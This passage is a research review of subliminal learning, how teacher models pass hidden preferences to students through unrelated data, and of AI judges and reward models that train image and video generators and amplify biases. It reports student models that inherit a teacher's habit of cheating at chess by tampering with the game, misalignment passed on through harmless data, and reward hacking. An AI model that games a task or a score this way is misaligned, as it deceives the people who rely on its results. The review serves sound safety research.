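Most experiments on subliminal learning use teachers that express love for something. These experiments can't show whether the student acquires that attitude or only mentions the subject more often, because a student that is merely more likely to mention cats will also name the cat as its favourite animal. Amjith and colleagues therefore trained students of a teacher that expresses hatred of cats. They gave the generator four prompts about a loved animal, such as "An animal I love.", and four about a hated one, such as "The animal I hate the most." The figures are again percentage-point increases over the original encoder.

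| Teacher | Prompts about a loved animal | Prompts about a hated animal |
|---|---|---|
| Loves cats | +16.5 | +25.2 |
| Hates cats | +7.8 | +15.1 |

The cat-hating teacher's students made cats more common as loved animals, whereas transferred hatred would have made them rarer. The increase was larger on the hate prompts than on the love prompts, but the difference was about the same for the cat-loving teacher's students. The cat-hating teacher produced a weaker version of the same effect. The topic of cats passed to the generator, but there is no sign that the attitude toward them did.

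On prompts about a loved animal, these students moved away from their teacher's verdict. The definition used here does not count that as transfer of the verdict, even though the teacher's data caused the change. However, the judge checked only whether a picture contained a cat, so this test would have missed cats that looked nastier.

The text answers are less clear-cut. When asked which animal they loved, the cat-hating teacher's students named a cat 39% of the time, compared with 42% for the cat-loving teacher's students and 8% for the original model. When asked which animal they hated, two of the cat-hating teacher's three students almost never named a cat, while the third named one in 60% of its answers. Some of the attitude did transfer for the colour crimson. Students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favourite colour 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of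 a teacher that hated it. Even so, both groups' representations of unrelated pictures shifted towards crimson by similar amounts.

Of the traits in these experiments, hating cats is the closest to a prohibition, so the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to transfer prohibitions this way. Amjith and colleagues think more of the attitude might transfer if the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word as well as the words it generated.

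### One vector added everywhere

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a teacher that only has a prompt about cats, because a system prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such teachers in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that a prompt like "You love cats" mostly acts like a fixed vector added to the model's hidden states. This vector makes the model favour cats, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model picks, for reasons unrelated to cats. A student with the same weights can reproduce those number choices by learning a similar vector, which makes it favour cats too.

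Two interventions support this account. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from a prompted teacher as it generated numbers, the students acquired almost none of the trait. When they added the vector to a model without the prompt, its numbers transmitted the trait. The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, students generally acquired a preference for those whose vectors most changed the original model's preferences, and did not acquire one for the four whose vectors had no effect.

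It would also explain why the two models need a common origin. The same vector represents something different in another model, and a preference for cats there has different side effects on number choices. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds evidence that these side effects come from accidental details of the weights. Adding random noise to the shared model's weights before the experiment made transfer substantially stronger but hardly changed the model's preferences.

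Amjith's team tested the same idea on pictures. They computed each student's *constant vector*, its average change in hidden states over the words of a text:

$$v = \bar h_S^{\text{txt}} - \bar h_{\text{ref}}^{\text{txt}}$$

They then added $v$ to every position in the original model, including those that represent parts of an image. Without any training, this produced 211% of the students' image shift. The vector overshot partly because training had changed the students' processing of text more than their processing of images. In the generator, the vector made cats 7.2 percentage points more common, compared with 5.3 points for the cat students on the same prompts.

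A uniform change across the prompt may also explain why animals appeared in the pictures and colours didn't. The researchers measured how the hidden states differ between "A dress." and "A crimson dress.", then added that difference to a prompt that didn't mention the colour. This produced a crimson dress when they added it to the word "dress" alone, but little crimson when they spread it over the whole prompt. The corresponding change for a cat worked even when spread over every word. But location can't be the only reason, because the colour still didn't appear when the researchers put a colour student's vector on the noun alone, at up to eight times its normal size.

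### Reading the trait from the weights

An engineer who downloads a text encoder can't tell from ordinary pictures whether it has acquired a liking for teal. Amjith and colleagues developed a *weight lens* that looks for such traits in the weights. It needs the original model for comparison, but not the training data. Let $\Delta W_m$ be the change that training made to weight matrix $m$, and let $\hat\tau_w$ be a vector of length 1 that represents the word $w$ in the original model. The score of the word is

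$$s(w) = \sum_m \big\lVert \hat\tau_w^{\top}\,\Delta W_m \big\rVert^2$$

A high score means that training gave the matrices a strong effect along that word's direction. Among 12,688 English words, the student's own trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. In most of the misses, a closely related word ranked first, such as "kitten" instead of "cat" or "turquoise" instead of "teal". The trait ranked first for 14 of the 15 colour students, even though their colours never appeared in the pictures. Some word always ranks first, even for a student without a trait, so the team also compared scores with those of ten neutral students. This comparison separated students with a trait from those without one almost perfectly.

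The lens did much worse at identifying what a teacher hated. For students whose teachers hated something, the top words were words like "coward" and "stressful", and the hated thing typically ranked around 1,000th. Squaring the effect also removes its sign, so the score is the same whether the push is towards a word or away from it. The team therefore tried whole phrases and used more layers of the network. The correct phrase, such as "hate owl", then ranked first among 90 candidates for 11 of these 19 students. For 18 of them, it ranked above the same phrase with "love" in place of "hate".

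The attitude therefore reached the students' weights but didn't determine which animal appeared in the pictures. This is probably because a prompt for an unnamed animal forces the generator to pick a species, and a slight lean towards cats is enough to make it pick a cat. Disgust towards cats doesn't indicate which species to draw instead, and training a generator to draw what captions describe doesn't teach it to respond to disgust by leaving cats out.

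### Traits that travel together

A student doesn't always acquire the exact trait that its teacher had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students of teachers with each of 30 favourite colours, 30 animals and 30 cities, and measured how every possible answer changed. For a teacher with trait $z$ and a possible answer $z'$, their measure is

$$\mathrm{SL}(z,z') = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{student}}(z'\mid q)}{p_{\text{original}}(z'\mid q)}\right]$$

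averaged over ten questions $q$, such as "What's your favorite color?" A positive value means that training made the answer more likely. Across 900 combinations of teacher and training condition, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait in 75.3%. In 56.4%, an answer from the same group did, such as another shade of the same hue. One teacher that preferred emerald raised "green" more than "emerald".

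In one case, the teacher's favourite colour was vermilion. Early in training, the student's probabilities for "red", "crimson", "scarlet" and "vermilion" all rose by similar amounts. By the end, "red" was roughly 50,000 times as likely as in a control student and "scarlet" about 500 times as likely, but "vermilion" was only about 17% more likely.

Zhao and Zhong also gave single teachers two favourite colours. The student's preference for one colour rose while its preference for the other fell in 58% of pairs whose vectors pointed in opposing directions, against 22% of pairs whose vectors pointed in similar directions. A teacher with two competing values might thus pass on one at the expense of the other. The student might also learn a related value, such as general timidity instead of concern for people's safety, but these experiments covered only simple preferences.

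### How fragile the effect is, and how far it may reach

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found that the transfer of traits through unrelated data depends on the rank of the LoRA correction, which sets how complex a change it can make. In Qwen2.5-7B, cat preferences transferred most strongly at rank 8 and eagle preferences at rank 64. Higher ranks weakened the effect, and training all the weights removed it. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student, trained under a prompt that called it ChatGPT, named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt but in only 0.9% under Qwen's usual one.

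The dependence on LoRA may not hold for every model. When Amjith and colleagues trained all the weights of two cat students' language models, Qwen-Image drew cats 21.4 percentage points more often for the prompt "My favorite animal.", compared with 9.9 points for LoRA students on the same samples. The sample is only two students, but the result suggests that the effect isn't purely an artifact of LoRA.

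The need for a shared base model is a firmer limit. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) notes that the original preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. A small image classifier trained on a language model's labels doesn't share that model's starting weights either, so it is unlikely to pick up hidden traits this way. The systems at risk are those that contain a copy of the teacher's base model, as Qwen-Image does.

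Subliminal learning between text models can transfer more complex behaviour than a preference for an animal. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained a student on the teacher's probabilities for number sequences. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names. This conditional behaviour resembles a value more than a liking for cats does, because a value also has to apply in some situations and not in others. In another test, students of a teacher that cheated at chess by tampering with the game tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

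A single vector doesn't fully explain such complex traits. One teacher model had learned to predict the outputs of a small, randomly built network, and its student partly acquired this skill from unrelated text. On ordinary test inputs, an optimised vector explained 39% of the variation in the network's outputs and the student explained 38%. On inputs outside the usual range, the vector explained only 11% and the student 29%.

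Harmful behavior can also be transmitted through harmless data. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained teacher models to respond harmfully in one kind of task, such as giving medical advice, then had student models learn from them on harmless prompts. The students became misaligned, mostly on the teacher's own kind of task. The choice of harmless data affected how misaligned they became, while the teacher determined which tasks were affected. Learning from the teacher's probabilities transmitted more misalignment than learning from its written answers. These students produced only text. Amjith and colleagues list social biases among the more realistic traits that still need testing in images.

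## AI judges that train image and video generators

Hidden traits pass between models mainly when the two share a base model, but judgments can pass between any two models because the student only has to learn which outputs the teacher preferred. Developers of image generators therefore use a vision-language model as a *judge*. They write down what makes a picture good, have the judge score pictures against those criteria, and train the generator to produce pictures that score higher.

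### From prompts to a trained generator

One or more generators produce several pictures for each prompt in a collection, and the judge scores every picture on criteria such as beauty or how well it matches the prompt. The developers combine these scores into one number per picture. For any two pictures made from the same prompt $x$, the one with the higher number is the winner $y_w$ and the other is the loser $y_l$, unless they tie.

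The developers can fit a reward model to these pairs. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gives to the judge's choice:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the winner is 2 points behind. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the reward model gets wrong. The reward model is usually much smaller than the judge, so it can score the many pictures that a generator produces during reinforcement learning without using too much compute.

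*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does without a reward model and trains the generator on the pairs themselves. In a language model, DPO makes the winner more probable relative to the loser. The probability that a diffusion generator draws one exact picture is hard to compute, so the diffusion version of DPO looks at how well the generator removes noise from that picture. Sargent, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VLIC*, use this version to train a system that compresses photographs. Let $y_t$ be picture $y$ after mixing in noise $\epsilon$ at step $t$. The generator estimates the noise as $\epsilon_\theta$, and a frozen copy from before training estimates it as $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$. The change in error and the loss are

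$$\Delta(y) = \lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(y_t,x,t)\rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(y_t,x,t)\rVert^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\,\omega_t\big(\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how far the generator may move from the frozen copy, and $\omega_t$ weights the noise levels. The loss falls when the generator improves more on winners than on losers. The input $x$ is the original photograph in the compression system and the prompt in a text-to-image generator.

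Developers can also do without pairs. They ask the judge a yes-or-no question about a single picture, such as "Does this picture match the prompt?", and use the probability of "yes" as the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}$$

Like the AI feedback in *Constitutional AI*, this reward reflects the judge's uncertainty. A picture might receive 0.6 instead of 1 if the judgment is uncertain. The developers choose the question, so the same procedure would train a very different generator if they chose "Is this picture suitable for a child?"

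### Training with and without harmlessness labels

The clearest test of whether a value survives this process comes from Wu, Huang and Wei (2024). In *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*, they built VisionPrefer, a dataset of 1.2 million preferences from GPT-4 Vision. They collected real users' prompts, removed the most explicit ones and used four generators to make pictures from the rest. GPT-4 Vision then rated each picture from 1 to 5 on prompt following, aesthetics, fidelity (for example, whether hands have five fingers) and harmlessness. The labelling took about 15 days. One of the largest earlier datasets had needed 57 trained annotators.

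The harmlessness scale gives a 1 to explicit sexual content, real violence or privacy violations, a 3 to political and social commentary, a 4 to mild satire, and a 5 to pictures suitable for everyone. A political cartoon therefore counts as less harmless than a landscape. GPT-4 Vision could apply the scale strictly. For example, it gave a 3 to a picture of a person by a window, generated for a prompt about minimalist summer architecture, because the pose might seem suggestive.

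Wu and colleagues averaged the four ratings to decide which picture won, so a harmful picture could win if its other ratings were high enough. A picture with a 1 for harmlessness and 5s for everything else averages 4.0, which beats a completely harmless picture with 3s for everything else, at 3.5. GPT-4 Vision also gave most pictures a 5 for harmlessness, so the harmlessness rating probably decided few of the comparisons.

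The reward model trained on these averages predicted human choices about as well as the best models trained on human preferences (70.5% against 71.3%, averaged over three test sets). The team used it to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, then gave the fine-tuned generator unsafe prompts. An automatic detector flagged 4.4% of the 1,000 pictures it checked. When the team repeated the training without the harmlessness ratings, the detector flagged 20.2%. With HPS v2 and PickScore, two reward models trained on human preferences, the figures were 21.1% and 22.3%.

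The informative comparison is between 4.4% and 20.2%, because the judge and the generator were the same in both cases. Leaving out one rating gave the other three slightly more weight, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of almost 16 percentage points. If the detector's verdict can substitute for GPT-4 Vision's, this difference is $T$ from the definition of transfer.

The datasets behind HPS v2 and PickScore record only which picture people preferred overall, with no separate rating for harm, so the high figures for these two don't show that people give less weight to harm than GPT-4 Vision does. Wu and colleagues also give no figure for Stable Diffusion before fine-tuning, so training on human preferences may have made it less safe or changed nothing.

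The detector, which comes with a widely used software library for diffusion models, mainly checks for sexual content. A low rate of flagged pictures is therefore weak evidence about violence, discrimination or privacy, which the harmlessness scale also covers. However, the detector is independent of the judge. The generator never trained on the detector's outputs, so it can't have learned to exploit the detector's particular errors.

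It also judges only the picture, which can pass either because the generator drew a milder version of the scene or because it failed to draw the scene at all. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SAFESORA*, gave harmful prompts to four open video generators and found that most of the harmless videos were harmless because the generators had followed the prompt badly. General incompetence probably doesn't explain the 4.4%, since people preferred the fine-tuned generator's pictures to the original's about 58% of the time on ordinary prompts. But the team did not test the fine-tuned generator on harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a swimmer or a classical statue, where an overcautious generator would do badly.

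It is less clear whose value the generator acquired, because the researchers wrote the harmlessness scale and GPT-4 Vision applied it. The researchers also collected labels from Gemini Pro Vision and LLaVA, but compared only how well each model's labels predicted human preferences. If generators trained on those labels had been about as safe, the safety would have come mostly from the written scale and little from GPT-4 Vision's own values.

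GPT-4 Vision wrote a short reason for every rating, but the training used only the numerical ratings. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that examples of good conduct transferred much better in language models when they came with written reasoning. Neither of the loss functions above uses reasons, so the generator can learn only from the images why one was rated lower than the other.

### Where AI judges agree with people

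An AI judge can only pass on judgments that it gets right, and its accuracy varies by criterion. For *MJ-BENCH*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) collected pairs of pictures in which one is clearly better, and had people check every pair. To make many of the safety pairs, they removed the one or two most toxic words from a prompt and generated a picture from each version. For the quality pairs, they distorted or blurred part of a good picture, such as a hand.

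To test for bias, they showed the judge versions of the same picture edited to vary the person's age, race, gender or other traits, and asked how likely the person was to have a given occupation. A fair judge would give every version the same score. The table shows how often each judge picked the better picture, excluding ties, with the share when ties count as errors in brackets. The last column shows the share of pairs of people that the judge scored nearly equally. All figures are percentages.

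| Judge | Safety | Quality | Equal scores for different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0 (35.3) | 98.7 (97.6) | 65.8 |
| GPT-4 Vision | 97.6 (26.5) | 96.5 (90.4) | 79.0 |
| Gemini Ultra | 95.1 (13.1) | 96.7 (55.7) | 55.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.9 (13.4) | 70.4 (11.9) | 57.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7b | 50.2 (24.8) | 51.6 (12.4) | 83.7 |
| HPS v2.1 | 41.3 (18.8) | 93.5 (67.3) | 55.0 |
| PickScore | 42.2 (37.2) | 89.6 (83.8) | 31.0 |

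The best commercial models of the time led on both safety and quality. The much smaller HPS v2.1 and PickScore came close to them on quality and beat the open vision-language models. On safety, though, they chose the unsafe picture more often than the safe one, probably because they reward a close match to the prompt and the unsafe picture often matched it better. This fits the high share of flagged pictures that such models led to in Wu's experiment.

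The figures in brackets matter for training because the generator learns nothing from a tie. GPT-4o was never wrong about safety when it preferred one image, but it had no preference in about two thirds of the pairs. LLaVA-1.5-7b looks like the fairest judge in the bias column, but it was close to guessing on safety and quality, and a judge that can't tell pictures apart will give similar scores to everyone.

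Chen and colleagues then used DPO to train copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the verdicts of six judges, and asked people to rank the results, with 1 as the best. On safety, the copy trained on Gemini Ultra's verdicts came first with an average rank of 1.64, and the copy trained on HPS v2.1's came last with 2.39. On matching the prompt, the HPS v2.1 copy came first (2.35) and the Gemini Ultra copy third (2.54). The judges' strengths and weaknesses therefore carried over to the generators, at least roughly. GPT-4o judged safety more accurately than Gemini Ultra, but its copy ranked behind Gemini Ultra's on safety, at 1.89.

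Some of what a judge passes on to a generator comes from the order of the pictures and the scoring scale. InternVL, an open model, chose the picture that better matched the prompt 75.8% of the time when that picture came first and 34.8% when it came second. For Qwen-VL-Chat, the figures were 31.1% and 73.0%. InternVL's accuracy was 27.6% when it scored pictures from 0 to 5 and 75.8% when it scored them from 0 to 10. The commercial models were more consistent.

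Developers can remove some of this noise. Sargent and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare each pair in both orders, repeated this with several random seeds and added up the results. They also discarded pairs for which Gemini's result differed from that of a conventional measure of image similarity. Such a filter would be risky for moral criteria, because a conventional measure doesn't detect harm and would therefore discard correct judgments more or less at random.

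For video, Dai and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human annotators. Their dataset contains 57,333 generated videos, which people labelled using 12 categories of harm, and 51,691 pairs of videos, which people compared separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o received up to ten still frames from each pair. It agreed closely with people about which harms a video contained, but much less about which of two videos they preferred. With more frames, its agreement on preferences fell towards the 50% expected from guessing.

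Dai and colleagues suggest that one frame is usually enough to recognise harm, whereas judging whether a video is informative requires following it over time. Agreement on harm may also look high because people found no harm in 76.3% of the videos, so a judge that called every video harmless would agree with them about three quarters of the time. Newer judges can process whole videos, so the gap in preferences has probably narrowed since 2024.

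In the same data, people's verdicts about helpfulness contradicted their verdicts about harmlessness in 53.4% of cases on prompts that might lead to harmful videos. A judge that gives such videos a single score therefore often has to choose between the two values. Whoever sets the weights for that score decides how much harm a more helpful video may contain.

Dai and colleagues trained a separate model on each of the two kinds of human verdict and took a weighted sum of their scores. They repeatedly had a video generator produce several videos, picked the one with the highest score and fine-tuned the generator on it. The videos became clearly more helpful but hardly less harmful. A chat model can turn down a harmful request and explain why, but it is unclear what a refusal would look like from a generator that only produces video. The training could therefore only favour the least harmful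 of the videos that the generator produced.

### What current judges have to score

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) includes the full instructions for the judge that trained its image generator. Tencent's *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes four vision-language reward models for image generation and a checklist for image editing. The table compares their criteria with those of the 2024 dataset.

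| Judge | Criteria | Harm or fairness included? |
|---|---|---|
| VisionPrefer | Prompt following, aesthetics, fidelity, harmlessness | Yes |
| *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* | Subjects and their number, attributes, layout, actions and poses, scene and style, written text, technical image quality | No |
| *WeLM-Image*, generation | Match to the prompt, aesthetics, written text, visual naturalness | No |
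| *WeLM-Image*, editing | Prompt following, consistency with the original, visual quality | No |

The newer judges are far more precise than GPT-4 Vision was in 2024. For example, Tencent's system splits each prompt into separate requirements before the generator makes a picture, and the judge checks every picture against that list. But these judges check only whether a picture is accurate and well made. Either company may deal with harm at other stages, such as by filtering training pictures or users' prompts, in which case the judge would contribute nothing to preventing harm.

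A judge that scores only accuracy can even work against harmlessness. NVIDIA's reward combines the match to the prompt with technical quality, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$R = 0.7\,r_{\text{match}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{quality}}$$

If the requested subject is missing or badly wrong, the judge's rules limit $r_{\text{match}}$ to 0.35. Suppose the training data included a request for a bloodied corpse on a sidewalk. A perfect picture of the corpse would score 1, while a beautiful picture of a sleeping man would score at most 0.7 × 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.545, so training would favour the gory picture.

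Tencent's reward for editing is stricter still. With $r_P$ for prompt following, $r_C$ for consistency and $r_Q$ for visual quality, it is

$$r_{\text{edit}} = r_P\,(0.4 + 0.4\,r_C + 0.2\,r_Q)$$

The formula makes sense for ordinary requests because it stops a generator from getting a high score by returning the original photograph unchanged. But if a request is to undress the person in the photograph, returning the original would be the right response, and it would score close to zero.

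A judge can also pass on preferences that nobody asked it to score. Tencent's aesthetic reward covers composition, lighting, colour harmony, texture and overall visual appeal, and it counts for more when the prompt asks for a portrait. The judge's taste in faces can affect its score for overall appeal, and optimising the generator for that score can amplify the taste until it changes who appears in the pictures. NVIDIA leaves less room for such preferences by telling its judge to rely on visible evidence and ignore visual appeal.

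Adding harmlessness to the list of criteria would help only if the candidate pictures differ in it. NVIDIA's generator draws 32 pictures for each prompt, and training depends on how each reward $R_i$ compares with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\mu}{s+\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Pictures with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and the others less likely. If all 32 pictures are equally gory, a harmlessness score lowers every reward by the same amount and $A_i$ stays the same. The system also discards any group whose scores for matching the prompt differ by less than 2 points out of 10. A group of pictures that all match the prompt well, some of them gory and some restrained, would be ideal for teaching restraint, but this rule would throw it away.

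## What optimisation does to a judge's preferences

Training a generator on a judge's scores exaggerates the judge's preferences. If a judge scores one kind of picture slightly higher than another, the trained generator may produce almost only the first kind, even though nobody asked the judge about that difference.

### How a small preference grows

A generator that pursued the score at any cost would end up drawing only the few pictures that score highest. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original generator. Let $p_0(y\mid x)$ be the original probability of picture $y$ for prompt $x$, $p$ the new probability and $r$ the judge's score. Training then maximises

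$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

The KL term measures how far the new generator has moved, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best solution is

$$p^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, substitute $p^*$ into the objective, which becomes $J(p)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. Only the last term depends on $p$, and it is smallest when $p=p^*$.

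If all pictures of kind A score $r_A$ and all pictures of kind B score $r_B$, the odds between the two kinds change to

$$\frac{p^*(A)}{p^*(B)} = \frac{p_0(A)}{p_0(B)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose a generator draws men and women equally often for the prompt "a doctor at work", and a reward model scores the pictures of men 0.2 higher. With $\beta=0.05$, training multiplies the odds of drawing a man by $e^4$, or about 55, so the generator ends up drawing about 98 men for every 2 women. Yet under the formula that developers use to fit reward models to pairs, a lead of 0.2 means that the judge picks the man in only 55% of comparisons. With $\beta=1$, the generator would also draw men 55% of the time, so the exaggeration comes from the weak penalty for moving away from the original generator. With $\beta=0.05$, the same lead of 0.2 would also raise a rare kind of picture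 from 10% of the output to 86%.

A larger penalty limits the exaggeration, but also the improvement that the developers wanted. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 to score higher on PickScore. Its score rose from 21.70 to 22.82 without the penalty, but only to 21.84 with it.

Group-based training, which NVIDIA's system uses, can also exaggerate small differences, because it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. If half of the pictures in a group score 0.2 higher than the other half and the scores don't otherwise differ, the two halves receive values of +1 and −1. A difference of 0.002 would produce almost the same values.

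The formula describes an ideal end point. Real training usually stops earlier, and it can't make a picture more common if the generator never produces it. The formula therefore predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

### Changes in who appears in pictures

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested the direction in which several widely used reward models push a picture. They didn't train a generator. Instead, they kept the generator $G$ fixed and adjusted its starting noise $\epsilon$ to raise the score $R$:

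$$\epsilon_{t+1} = \epsilon_t + \eta\,\nabla_{\epsilon_t}\Big[K(\epsilon_t) + \lambda\,R\big(G(\epsilon_t,x),x\big)\Big]$$

The gradient $\nabla$ gives the direction in which the quantity in brackets rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of each step. The term $K$ keeps the noise similar to ordinary random noise, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the score. After 100 steps, the picture the generator draws for the same prompt usually scores higher.

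To study race, the team used prompts that mentioned only an occupation, such as a doctor working in a hospital, and looked for noise that produced a person of a chosen race and gender. They then optimised that noise. They classified the person before and after optimisation by comparing each picture with photographs of people who had stated their own race.

After optimisation with HPS or ImageReward, the classifier labelled more than 80% of the pictures of Black people as White. Of the people who were not White at the start, 89.2% became White with HPS and 76.1% with ImageReward, while nearly all the White people stayed White. Minimising the score instead left most people's race unchanged. Optimisation with ImageReward also changed more than 39% of the women into men.

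The classifier relies on CLIP, and HPS is a fine-tuned CLIP, so some changes that raise the HPS score may affect the classifier more than a human viewer. But ImageReward is built on a different network and had a similar effect, so this probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

PickScore had a different effect. The team asked for full-length photos of men and women doing ordinary things, such as riding a bike or eating a banana. Optimising for PickScore increased the share of pictures that a detector flagged as sexualised, by 19 percentage points for women and 7 points for men.

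The reward models' scores help to explain the drift in race. Abdel Magid and colleagues had the models score sets of pictures that differed only in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest even when the prompt asked for someone "dishonest", so optimisation would favour White people whatever the prompt said. For occupations, the models tended to give higher scores to the gender that mostly does the job. The exceptions were a substantial number of jobs that mostly women do, where the models scored men higher.

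These experiments optimised one image at a time, with generators that produce an image in a single step. A generator trained on the same scores might respond differently, because training changes its images for every prompt at once.

### From human choices to generated videos

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced gender preferences from people's choices through reward models to the videos made by a trained generator. They used 42 activities, such as baking, reading and fishing. In two datasets of human choices between pictures, they found pairs with a man in one picture and a woman in the other, and counted which one people had picked. They then had each reward model score pictures of men and women doing the same thing, for a prompt that didn't mention gender. Finally, they trained copies of one video generator, each with a different reward model. Three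 vision-language models classified the people in the videos, and their gender labels closely matched those of human annotators.

The score gap in the table is the average score for men minus the average score for women, in standard deviations.

| Reward model | Human choices it learned from | Score gap | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | 90% |
| HPS v2.0 | Favoured men in 18 of 26 activities | +0.60 | 96% |
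| PickScore | Favoured women in 11 of 18 activities | −0.12 | 69% |
| HPS v2.1 | Unpublished | −0.10 | 61% |

In all three cases, the videos shifted toward the reward model's preference. A slight preference was enough to cause a large shift. HPS v2.1 scored women only a tenth of a standard deviation higher than men, yet the share of men in the videos fell from 90% to 61%. This brought the videos closer to balance only because the generator had originally shown mostly men.

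The sizes of the shifts are harder to predict. HPS v2.0's preference was six times as strong as HPS v2.1's, but training with HPS v2.0 multiplied the odds by only about 2.4, compared with 5.8 for HPS v2.1. One possible reason is that the team measured these preferences on still pictures from another generator, which may differ from the video frames the reward models scored during training.

The link to human choices is also well supported only for HPS v2.0. The developers fine-tuned all three reward models from CLIP, which already scored women 0.07 higher. More than half of the preference for women in PickScore and HPS v2.1 therefore existed before they were trained on any human choices.

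Other rewards can outweigh a reward model's preference. The video generator T2V-Turbo-V1 was trained with HPS v2.1 and two other reward models. About 92% of the people in its videos were men, up from 88% for the generator it was built on.

The results for ethnicity are less clear, because several of the published scores are lower than the paper's definition allows. The scores make sense if the team compared each group's share with an equal split among only the groups that appeared in the videos. In that case, the share of people who were White hardly changed, from about 89% before training to between 87% and 93% afterwards. But the number of groups that appeared fell from four to two with both versions of HPS.

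### Attractive faces

People's judgments of picture quality depend partly on how attractive the faces are. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, had 47 people rank sets of four faces and told them that AI had generated all the faces, though two in each set were real photographs. Some people ranked the faces by image quality and others by aesthetic preference, and everyone then rated how attractive each face was.

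The researchers compared only the two real photographs in each set, so flaws in generated pictures couldn't explain the result. Participants tended to rank the more attractive face higher. This tendency was weaker, but still present, when the researchers asked about quality. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so the rankings may have influenced the ratings.

Reward models trained on such choices show the same preference. Mannering and colleagues edited 100 photographs along 40 attributes, such as age, hair colour and attractiveness, and measured how the models' scores changed. In four of the five reward models trained on human preferences, attractiveness correlated more strongly with the score than any other attribute did: 0.68 for HPS v2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPS v3 and 0.49 for MPS. In the fifth, ImageReward, the correlation was 0.30.

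The researchers also checked several other explanations. Two controls that had not learned from this kind of preference data, CLIP and an aesthetic predictor, showed no preference for attractive faces. Several of the reward models were built from CLIP, so their preference probably came from the human choices. It persisted with four kinds of caption, except in ImageReward, where it disappeared when a language model wrote the captions. Because the editing might have changed the quality of the pictures as well as the faces, the team also tested HPS v3 on unedited photographs. The correlation was 0.35 in both collections.

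The effect on generated pictures was strong enough to override the prompt. The researchers asked the generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the noise for 20 steps to raise the HPS v2.1 score. The average attractiveness of the faces, as measured by a network trained on human ratings, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. HPS v2.1 is supposed to reward a match to the prompt, so raising the score should have made the faces less attractive.

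In a smaller test with 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and 3 from female to male, which fits the slight preference for women that Cai and colleagues found in HPS v2.1. Fine-tuning two generators on HPS v2.1 and PickScore had a similar effect to adjusting the noise, making the faces more attractive, younger and more often female.

### Human choices and language-model judges

Most of these reward models learned from people's choices between pictures, so the audits show what optimisation does to a preference but provide little evidence about what language models value.

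VQAScore is closer to a language-model judge. Its score is the probability that a question-answering model answers "yes" when asked whether a picture shows what the prompt describes. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that it ranked pictures of White people above pictures of Black people when the prompt described someone positively, and the reverse when the description was negative. This happened in all three of their collections of matched pictures. Race should have been irrelevant, because the question was only whether the picture matched the description.

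The researchers scored pictures with VQAScore but did not optimise a picture or a generator for it. If training followed the formula above, a generator trained on VQAScore would draw more Black people when prompted for someone dishonest and more White people when prompted for someone honest. An audit that used only neutral prompts could miss this, because the two tendencies might cancel out on average.

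Stronger language models aren't free of such differences either. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o often scored different people unequally for the same occupation.

### Reward hacking in images

A preference for attractive faces is different from reward hacking, although both raise the score in ways the developers didn't intend. If the people who made the original choices saw the results of training, they would probably still pick the attractive face, but they would reject the pictures that reward hacking produces, such as a cow with six legs.

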